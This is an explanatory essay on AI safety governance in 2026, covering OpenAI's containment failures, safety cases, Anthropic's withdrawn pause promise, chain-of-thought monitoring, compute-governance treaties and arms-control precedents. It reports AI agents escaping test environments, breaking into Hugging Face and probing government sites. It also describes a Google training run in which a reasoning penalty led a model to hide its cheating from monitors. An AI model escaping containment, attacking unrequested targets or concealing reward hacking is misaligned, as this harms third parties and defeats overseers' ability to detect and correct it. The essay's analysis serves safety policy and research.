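In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and hadn't covered every training run in which a model could use tools. It spent the next few months catching up:

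| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one by one |
| 7 August | Decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might be dangerously good at hacking, and began monitoring all its tool use |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run |
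| Late September | Paused training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, after a model in training reached the internet |
| 28 September | Published guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | Described a system of staged reviews and a central way to halt its models |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and a score is used to reinforce whatever worked. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases.

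IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI's early safety case had relied on the false assumption that a model in training couldn't reach the live internet. On 20 September, a model did so through a gap in the filter that limits which internet addresses a computer can look up, and asked an outside chatbot a question.

In OpenAI's September run, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), and the run continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. With that system and a quick decision, the run would have ended in under 19 minutes instead of nearly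 three hours. A faster halt system would not reduce the time needed to detect the problem, which accounts for most of those 19 minutes.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November document, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Containment is tightest during research. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives the company's reasons in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026): models at that stage haven't finished safety training, nobody looks at most of what they do, and researchers sometimes run them in very large groups, such as the 10,000 agents OpenAI put to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. The company's own staff and a board committee oversee the reviews, and outside testers take part only before the public release of the most capable models.

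So a company can adopt practices like these late. OpenAI took about four and a half months to get from the July break-in to the November document, though it reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the company expects to pause again, so it may still be catching up.

Starting earlier would also have had drawbacks. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers, and in 2024 the company would have used much of that extra computing on models with little ability to escape. It would also have known less about what to guard against. Most of its main safety document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it described were still theoretical, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out.

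If a company waits for an accident before it reforms, the damage may be impossible to repair. If each escape has a 5 per cent chance of doing such damage, a company that fixes its controls only after the second escape has run a risk of almost 10 per cent. Reforming after an accident also depends on somebody noticing it. In June an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government site for Medicare statistics, and the authorities didn't hear about it until September. Anyone who claims that companies must adopt an operating practice now should therefore explain why the first bad accident would do permanent damage or go unnoticed, or why a company would have less than a few months to react.

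### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic started early, with version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the safeguards each level needed. According to the wording quoted in PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards fall behind.

Anthropic revised the policy several times. Version 2.2, in May 2025, narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer covered some employees with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. Eight days later, the company applied that level for the first time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation, according to Firstpost.

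Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead offers recommendations for the whole industry, a public roadmap of safety goals, and regular risk reports with rules for outside review. These measures may give outsiders more information than the old policy did, but they don't oblige the company to stop. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that the roadmap had no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend.

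The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders had concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. He asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic couldn't. In the company's defence, the policy had always allowed for revision, and Anthropic had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't match them. But that exception made the promise weakest when Anthropic was most likely to want to break it.

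Campaigners sometimes urge companies to make safety promises now, before competition makes such promises too difficult. Anthropic's experience supports their prediction about competition, since the pressure it faced would have stopped it from making its 2023 promise in 2026. But the same pressure also led Anthropic to withdraw that promise, so promising early helps only if something makes the promise hard to abandon.

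OpenAI's written promise may have worked slightly better. Its Preparedness Framework said that if a model reached "Critical" risk, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in July that some safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own red lines. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced the two-week pause. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face break-in, and Fortune (2026) noted that the framework had committed the company to pausing.

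It is debatable whether this counts as a halt, since some Astra training continued under the new controls and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. The company was also rewriting the framework at the time. Still, outsiders could hold OpenAI to its promise. Anthropic no longer had such a promise, and argued in August that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has since admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations.

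Publishing a safety framework was voluntary in 2023, but California and the EU now require large developers to have one, which makes this part of the early policies harder to withdraw. A company can still remove a promise to pause, but California's SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any significant change to its framework within 30 days. The early policies therefore made a lasting difference mainly by giving legislators something to copy.

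A pause that depends on rivals is even harder to arrange late. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with other laboratories. Competitors might not agree, and coordinating with them carries legal risk. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow down had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A company can install a halt system on its own at any time, but it may need a government's permission to agree with competitors on how fast to proceed.

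### How training can hide a model's reasoning

OpenAI could improve its monitoring in a few months partly because its models still write much of their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. A monitor, usually another AI model, can check this reasoning, called a chain of thought, for signs that the model intends to cheat or break out.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning a "fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its roughly 40 authors include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The opportunity exists because a model has to write out intermediate steps to solve a hard enough problem, so its plan is hard to keep out of the text. It is fragile because no developer set out to make models readable, and a developer could lose the benefit by changing how it trains or builds them.

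Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning is the simplest way to lose the ability to detect cheating by reading that reasoning. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a programming test. An honest attempt passes four times in ten, so it earns 0.4 points on average, while cheating always passes. If the developer subtracts 0.7 points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, open cheating earns only 0.3, less than an honest attempt. But cheating without mentioning it still earns the full point, so training favours hidden cheating.

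A developer could also switch to latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate steps forward as lists of numbers instead of words. The developer might do this to save time or money, not to hide anything, but a monitor would have no written reasoning to read.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a later training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning by mistake. According to the accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), language about cheating became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

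Suppose that the model cheated 100 times at the start and, going by those features, 126 times at the end. About 89 of the cheats at the start and 80 at the end would have appeared in its reasoning. Someone monitoring only that reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by a tenth, when it had risen by a quarter. Counting suspicious words would have suggested an even larger fall.

The run was small and wasn't part of any model that Google released, so the figures may not carry over to larger runs. But in a comparable run where the penalty didn't take the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its cheats about as often as before, so penalising the reasoning probably caused the drop. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

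A developer can also lose some of this visibility without noticing. Cheng observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model can. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed a low-effort way to track this visibility, in which a language model rates how easy the reasoning is to follow and how fully it shows what led to the answer.

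### Whether readable reasoning can come back

A single bad training run does not permanently close the window. The developer can return to a copy of the model saved before the mistake, or train another from scratch. After the September escape, OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a fresh run instead. Redoing the work can waste a lot of money, but the company gets back roughly what it had.

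A company whose model has become harder to monitor may not need to retrain it from scratch. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can make a model's reasoning more useful to a monitor, even after earlier changes made it less useful. It also links the improvement to reasoning that more faithfully reflects how the model reached its answer. This is the best evidence so far that the loss isn't permanent. Nobody yet knows whether the gains would last through more training or remain when a model is trying to evade the monitor.

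The paper distinguishes several reasons why monitoring might fail. The monitor may misread clear reasoning, which a better monitor would fix. The reasoning may be relevant but hard to understand. The worst case is that the information is missing, because no monitor can recover what the model never wrote. Recent frontier models can do more without writing out their steps, which the paper acknowledges already casts doubt on the future of this kind of monitoring.

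That trend is harder to reverse than a misplaced penalty, which a company can undo with one training run. If the best models came to reason without words, a company that went back to words would have a slower or more expensive product than its rivals every year. That disadvantage can keep a whole industry using wordless reasoning, even though any one company could switch back. Korbak and colleagues' warning is therefore best read as a claim that going back will become more expensive over time, and may stop being feasible if wordless reasoning becomes much better than the readable kind. Researchers could test this by tracking how hard a problem has to be before a model needs to write anything down.

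Companies could still monitor their models after losing the ability to read their reasoning. OpenAI's system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and its later stages also look at what the model does. But OpenAI made its late reforms while it could still read much of the reasoning, and a company that waited until the reasoning was unreadable would have a harder job.

A company that isn't sure whether this matters can promise not to penalise its models' reasoning in training, and drop the promise if it proves pointless. In the meantime, it gives up one way of training them. In the two-date model, this measure has a small L and is worth adopting now even if the window is sure to stay open.

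### Control of the company

Anthropic filed to go public on 26 October 2026. Fortune described the terms in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock, elects a majority of the board. A single share, held through a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control.

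The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the special share lets them do so without losing their voting majority. If they owned 10 per cent of the company between them and votes were proportional to shares, giving the stock away would reduce their voting power from 10 to 2 per cent, but under the filing it stays at 50.1 per cent.

A company can set up unequal voting rights far more easily before it lists than afterwards. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq accept new companies with unequal voting rights, but they don't let a listed company reduce the votes of its existing shareholders, for example by issuing founders new shares with extra votes. Working around this rule is hard. In 2016, four years after listing, Facebook proposed issuing shares without votes so that Mark Zuckerberg could give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued,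 and Facebook dropped the plan the following year, days before the trial.

The first day of trading is therefore close to a true cut-off for founders to secure control, with a clear date and mechanism. Founders who list with too much control can give some up later, but they can rarely regain it if they list with too little.

That is a good reason to settle the structure early, but it doesn't show that this structure is the right one. Investors who come to think the founders are reckless will have no way to remove them. The founders' control does lapse once fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but the company can amend it. Anyone who relies on the trust to keep Anthropic careful should find out who has to agree to an amendment.

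Control also doesn't guarantee any particular policy, because the structure lets the founders put safety ahead of profit but doesn't require them to. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause while it was still private, so pressure from public shareholders was not the reason.

Formal control can fail as well. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its legal power to dismiss Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days.

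### Researchers' bargaining power

That episode is also the best evidence for the claim that AI researchers should demand safety commitments now, because they will lose their bargaining power once AI can do their work. The employees won in 2023 because OpenAI was worth little without them. But they were trying to get their chief executive back, and it is harder to find a case where staff used the same threat to win a safety rule.

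In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

The effect of pressure on OpenAI in 2026 is harder to judge. Siddiqui reports that the company considered slowing down after resignations and public warnings from former researchers. But this was also after the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its most expensive plan, so nobody can say how much the resignations contributed.

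The mechanism is plausible, because a threat to leave is only as strong as the loss the company would suffer. But that loss may grow before it disappears. Suppose AI makes each researcher five times as productive but still needs the researcher to direct it. The company then loses five times as much work as before when a researcher leaves. If AI later needs no direction, the company loses almost nothing. Researchers would then be strongest shortly before their power collapsed, and those who waited for the best moment could easily miss it. If AI instead makes researchers easier to replace from the start, their power is already shrinking. When they lose it depends on how soon AI can do research by itself, which experts dispute.

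Researchers also have influence that doesn't depend on their labour being scarce. Someone who knows that a company has ignored a dangerous result can tell a regulator or a journalist, and SB 53 protects some people who do. This influence would weaken more slowly than their bargaining power, though a company with fewer staff would also have fewer people who could report a problem.

The claim is therefore reasonable, but it gives no date and doesn't specify what researchers should ask for. If they win a policy that managers can rewrite, the company can drop it once their threat to leave no longer matters, much as Google dropped its weapons promise seven years after the protest. They would do better to ask for safeguards that don't depend on the company still needing its researchers, such as an outside auditor with a contract, a legal right to report dangers, or, if the company hasn't gone public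 yet, a say in who elects the board.

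## International agreements and the control of AI chips

A company can install a halt system on its own, but a government that slows its own AI developers may only hand the lead to a rival. Most people who want worldwide limits therefore want an agreement that lets each country check that the others are complying. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) is the most detailed claim that the chance for such an agreement is disappearing. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. His paper is about the narrower question of whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided in a few years that they had to.

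### The regime Barnett wants to keep possible

Under the regime Barnett describes, governments would ban any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. They would move every large cluster of AI chips into data centres that inspectors can monitor, with equipment to check that nobody uses the chips for banned training. They would also track new chips from the factory to ensure that only monitored sites receive them. Some research would have to stop, mainly work that makes training cheaper or lets developers spread it over many sites. Each country would enforce these rules at home and let its rivals verify that it does. People could keep using today's AI systems, which Barnett doesn't consider dangerous enough to restrict.

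Governments would need much the same mechanisms for milder aims, such as slowing development or requiring particular safety techniques, but not for rules that rely on lawsuits or companies' own reports.

The regime concentrates on training because running a finished model is much harder to police. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, so inspectors trying to prevent training have to find one enormous building. Stopping people from running the finished model would require monitoring equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard, since a few chips can run it.

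Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because even if a government deleted every copy, its rivals would have no way to check. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a consumer drive, and a one-gigabit connection can copy them in a little over two hours. Training also leaves copies on many machines, because developers save the model repeatedly as they go.

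Publishing a model makes it even harder to control. If a developer has shared a model with ten partners, the police can visit all ten, though they can't be sure that nobody made another copy. Once thousands of strangers have downloaded it, the police have no list of who has it. Publication is therefore a real deadline for controlling a model, but only for that model. Publishing harmless models doesn't close any window, so the argument is about which model will be the first dangerous one.

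### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could put the regime out of reach, and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| How hard to undo | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible (5) | Better algorithms make training cheaper; a new kind of AI needs far less computing, or models gain dangerous abilities by running for longer; someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases one that can spread and survive without human help |
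| Difficult (6) | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of chip production; developers learn to train across many small sites; limits on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries, or the United States and China go to war |
| Reversible (4) | Someone defeats the chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspections; nobody is willing to punish violations |

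All five of the almost irreversible developments are knowledge or software, which people can't take back once others have copied it. Three of the four reversible ones are political. If Barnett is right, a campaigner who fails to persuade a government this year loses less than one who fails to prevent a discovery.

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and some are debatable. Losing track of chips may be less serious than it looks, because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, but better algorithms also let people do more with old chips.

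Barnett also marks which developments can cause others. Eight of the other fourteen can lead directly to someone training a dangerous model, so a reversible problem can have an irreversible result. For example, a state that refuses inspections this year may accept them next year, but any model it trained in the meantime will still exist.

Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" models includes those that could cause a disaster, those that could substantially help to develop such a model, and those that somebody could modify to do either. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that help already counts as substantial, governments have missed their chance to rely on training limits alone and would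 also have to monitor how the leading companies run their models. If it doesn't, someone has to say how much help would count, because otherwise people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the window has closed.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and inspectors ignore any cluster smaller than 1,000, the regime fails once the requirement has fallen a hundredfold. That would take 4.2 years at the slow rate and 1.1 years at the fast one. Barnett's example of when the whole approach would break down is a dangerous model that can be trained on one chip, which would take 10.5 years at the slow rate and 2.8 at the fast one. A government that negotiated for two years would finish about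 two years before the regime failed on the slow estimate, but almost a year too late on the fast one.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) examined the main stage of training between 2012 and 2023 and found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold a year. The sixtyfold figure, from Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher, measures how much less computing a newcomer needs to match a score someone else has already reached. Newcomers can learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' answers. If a treaty stopped anyone from building the first dangerous model, there would be no leader to copy, so the slower figure seems the better guide to how long a treaty would hold. The faster figure shows what might happen after a single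 violation.

Small hidden sites may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than either figure suggests. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the past progress came from methods that help most at large scale, and that progress for small models had been far slower.

A treaty that restricted research would also slow the yearly fall in the compute needed for training. If that compute fell by a factor of 1.5 each year instead of 3, the hundredfold margin would last 11.4 years. If governments waited two years before signing, while the threefold yearly fall continued, the margin would start at elevenfold and last 5.9 years. All these inputs except the threefold rate are invented, but some loss from delay is hard to avoid because a treaty can't undo earlier discoveries.

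### Where the chips are

Chip production remains extremely concentrated, as Miotti's account of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML showed, and Barnett thinks new chips will be much easier to track than those already sold. Ownership and location of existing chips are also fairly concentrated. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) found that about 75 per cent of the computing power in its dataset was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China, and that companies owned about 80 per cent of it. The data ended in March 2025 and covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total.

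The percentage of chips that governments can locate may be falsely reassuring, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the total that is. If the world has 2 million AI chips and governments can locate 95 per cent of them, 100,000 are missing, enough for one large training run. If the total grows to 10 million and governments can still locate 95 per cent, 500,000 are missing. Barnett makes this point about smaller countries, which have a modest share of the world's chips but a rapidly growing number of them.

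Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. By Barnett's figures, 140,000 chips would be enough to train a frontier model if one buyer had them all in one place. Smuggled chips tend to end up with many buyers, so they would matter more if developers got better at training across scattered sites. The wide range of the estimate also suggests that some chips are already unaccounted for.

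The United States has been trying to regain control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries' data centres. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that they have kept up partly by exploiting loopholes in earlier rules.

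Tighter controls may ease one of Barnett's problems by reducing the number of chips that go missing, but worsen another by giving China a stronger reason to build its own. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy under licence is the H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few of them while they "try to build out their own chip stack". He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, inspectors will have a second supply chain to watch, and Barnett rates the loss of a concentrated supply chain as difficult to undo.

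### Does an invisible deadline mean acting early?

Barnett concedes that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Nobody can say how many missing chips are too many, or predict before training what a model will be able to do. Governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett advises them to act early instead of waiting for clearer signals.

Not knowing when the point of no return will come isn't enough to justify acting early. It could come next spring or in 2045, or governments may have passed it already, in which case nothing they do now would be early. Acting early is justified only if there is also reason to think that the near-term risk is more than tiny, and if the burden of the early measures is small compared with what they protect.

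For example, suppose that the ability to restrain AI would be worth 1,000 if governments needed it, that there is a 10 per cent chance they will, and that they have a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it for good. A year's delay then loses 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 5 in expected value. A register of chips that costs 1 is easily worth having this year. A worldwide halt that costs 200 is not worth it just to preserve this ability, though it might be for other reasons. The deadline is equally unknown in both cases, so the different conclusions come from what the measures cost.

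Most of Barnett's proposals are closer to the register. Governments would find out where chips are, require new chips to report their location, fund ways to distinguish training from other uses, and make developers report what their models can do. Barnett calls the costs relatively small, which seems fair for these measures. It is less clear that this holds for the proposal to discourage sales to small buyers and have them rent computing from a few large data centres. Universities and start-ups would then depend on a handful of very big companies, which would have every reason to defend the arrangement. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* raises a similar concern about international restraint in general, warning that many versions would concentrate power and some would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian governments.

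Barnett also goes too far in saying that there are no reliable indicators before a point of no return. Governments can't see the point itself, but they can measure how much room they have left:

- Officials could pick 1,000 chips at random from manufacturers' sales records and see how many they can find.
- One agency could hide a cluster somewhere in its own country while another looked for it.
- Researchers could repeat the same old training run every year with the latest published methods, and record how much computing it took.
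- They could also track the largest model that anyone has trained across scattered sites.

If officials found 990 of the 1,000 chips this year and 995 the next, that would be good evidence that the window was still open on the hardware side, regardless of algorithmic progress. If they found 700 and then 600, Barnett's case for urgency would be much stronger, and the decline would help estimate how fast the window was closing. People argue about this window much more than they measure it, even though governments could run the first two tests without waiting for a treaty.

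### Bargaining before anyone knows who will win

Another claim about international agreements is that rivals will share power only while neither knows who will win. During that time, each side has a reason to insure itself against losing, but a side that pulls clearly ahead no longer does. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) relied on similar reasoning. It proposed that, before AI companies know which of them will earn enormous profits, they promise to give away part of any such profits they make.

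Suppose two countries each value total control of advanced AI at 100, half of it at 80 and none at 0. Half is worth more than 50 because it gives a country most of what it wants. If each has an even chance of winning the race, racing is worth 50 and sharing equally is worth 80, so both prefer to share. If one country's chance rises to 90 per cent, racing is worth 90 to that country, so it refuses to share.

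But the two countries don't have to share control equally. Suppose that 70 per cent of control is worth 92 to a country and 30 per cent is worth 55. The leader should still accept a 70–30 split, because racing is worth only 90 to it, and the other country should accept too, because racing is worth only 10 to it. As it becomes clearer who will win, the trailing side gets worse terms, but an agreement may remain possible until the leader is almost certain to win.

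Uncertainty doesn't guarantee an agreement either. If each country believes it has an 85 per cent chance of winning, at least one is wrong, but both refuse to share equally. A promise to share is also worth little if the winner can ignore it. Both countries would have to set up a way to enforce it beforehand, which again raises Barnett's problem of verification.

The two governments don't agree on who is ahead. Bessent considers China years behind in chips. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" in model capability. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks the American lead is far shorter than the many years of slower development that safety would require. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he therefore wants the United States to pause AI research first, to show China it is serious, and to resume slowly if negotiations fail. By the insurance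 argument, a pause could help because it would make the outcome of the race less certain, but it could also tempt China to take the lead.

### The end-2026 deadline

In the Global Call for AI Red Lines of 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, and more than 50 organisations urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. They wanted these limits to be in operation by then, with robust enforcement. As of early December 2026, governments have not agreed on any such limits.

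Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the day Amodei's essay appeared, the four biggest AI laboratories backed slower development, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

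At the United Nations later that month, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway, about one in nine UN members, declared that AI must stay under human control. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), for the campaigning Future of Life Institute, records that Amodei and Sam Altman briefed the Security Council the day after Guterres called for "responsible pacing" and Trump rejected any international scheme. Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted licences, criminal liability for executives and a halt to self-improving AI.

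Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington that week. Forlini had reported that experts expected no slowdown deal (*Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*, 2026), and there was none. But the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both official statements, which differ little except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

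Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI.

Amodei had ranked possible international agreements from easiest to hardest, as Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, reported. The ranking gives a rough measure of how far Washington and Beijing got:

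| Possible agreement, easiest first | Closest step by the United States and China |
|---|---|
| Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | An agreement, by Bessent's account, on humans in military decisions |
| Test models before release, perhaps through a world standards body | A dialogue about risks, with no common tests |
| Set a speed limit for AI that improves itself | None |
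| Limit the overall pace of development, or pause it | None |

Both governments are therefore still near the top of the table, while the Red Lines campaign wanted binding limits with enforcement. Some likely participants doubt the idea. China's state-run Global Times, in *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), described the American executives' call for a slowdown as an attempt to keep their market dominance. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic".

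The campaign's deadline of 31 December wasn't based on anything due to happen that day. As a political forecast it looks wrong, because governments and companies took the subject far more seriously in the autumn of 2026 than when the campaign began, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), published on 24 November, already reports a new deadline of late 2027.

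An agreement became easier to imagine but probably harder to enforce. If Barnett's range is right, the computing needed for a given ability will have fallen by a factor of 4 to about 185 between the campaign's launch and its deadline. A claim that "the window" is simply closing or opening is therefore right about either agreement or enforcement, but not both.

Amodei's claim has a better deadline. In July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents acted together and attacked targets that nobody had asked them to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet, which puts the deadline between March and September 2027. He also thinks that calls for a slowdown in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. If he is right, waiting three years had real benefits,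 and slowing down as early as possible would not have been best. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and wanted talks with China to go ahead while the export controls stayed in place.

People who expect an agreement also disagree about how it would come about. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts an emergency in which the president has to improvise without years of preparation. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the new US–China dialogue to start preparing verification measures now. The prediction is a good argument for IFP's proposal, because if leaders have only weeks to decide, they can use only the inspection methods that already exist. A chip, for example, can report its location only if it was built with that ability.

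### Three arms-control cases

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first, with controls to follow. The plan won a vote in the UN's atomic energy commission that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but was never adopted.

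This window did close. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and once both sides had hidden stocks of nuclear material, no inspector could be confident of having found everything. Later international controls were much weaker. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear material, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agree not to build bombs, but five may keep theirs.

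Still, the failure is hard to blame on delay. The United States made its offer within a year of Hiroshima, and many historians doubt that Stalin, who already had a bomb programme, would have accepted any version of it. An early proposal can fail because the trailing side sees it as the leader's way of staying ahead, much as the *Global Times* sees the calls for a slowdown.

Multiple-warhead missiles are a better example of how delay can do harm. In 1970 the United States began to deploy missiles that could each send several warheads to different targets. The Soviet Union had not yet tested one. Both countries proposed bans that year, but the American version required inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet version would have allowed the testing that the Americans had nearly finished and the Soviets still needed. Their 1972 agreement limited the number of missile launchers but not the number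 of warheads on each missile.

Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile. Before a country had tested multiple warheads, a ban on flight tests would have been fairly easy to check. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973, and after that a ban required much closer inspection. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled in the 1970s, and the Soviet number also grew enormously. Henry Kissinger, who had led the American side in the arms negotiations, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about the consequences of multiple warheads. Data centres pose the same inspection problem, because satellites can find them but can't show what the chips inside are doing.

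Later treaties recovered much of what had been lost. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted each missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had carried in tests. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under its counting rules and let inspectors look at the missiles. This binding limit on warheads took 19 years to reach. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that deeply suspicious rivals can accept intrusive inspections. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the most dangerous kind, but it never took effect.

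The 1995 ban on blinding lasers is an example of early action that worked. Several armies were developing lasers that could blind soldiers permanently, and a Chinese company was advertising one for sale. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s. Governments adopted the ban in October 1995, before any army had deployed such weapons widely. The United States cancelled one of its own lasers at about the same time. More than 100 countries have since joined.

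Armies gave up little under the ban on blinding laser weapons, because they could go on using lasers to aim weapons and measure distances. The ban was also easy to define, since it covered weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. That makes it a fair precedent for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, but a poor one for a limit on the most valuable technology that either superpower has.

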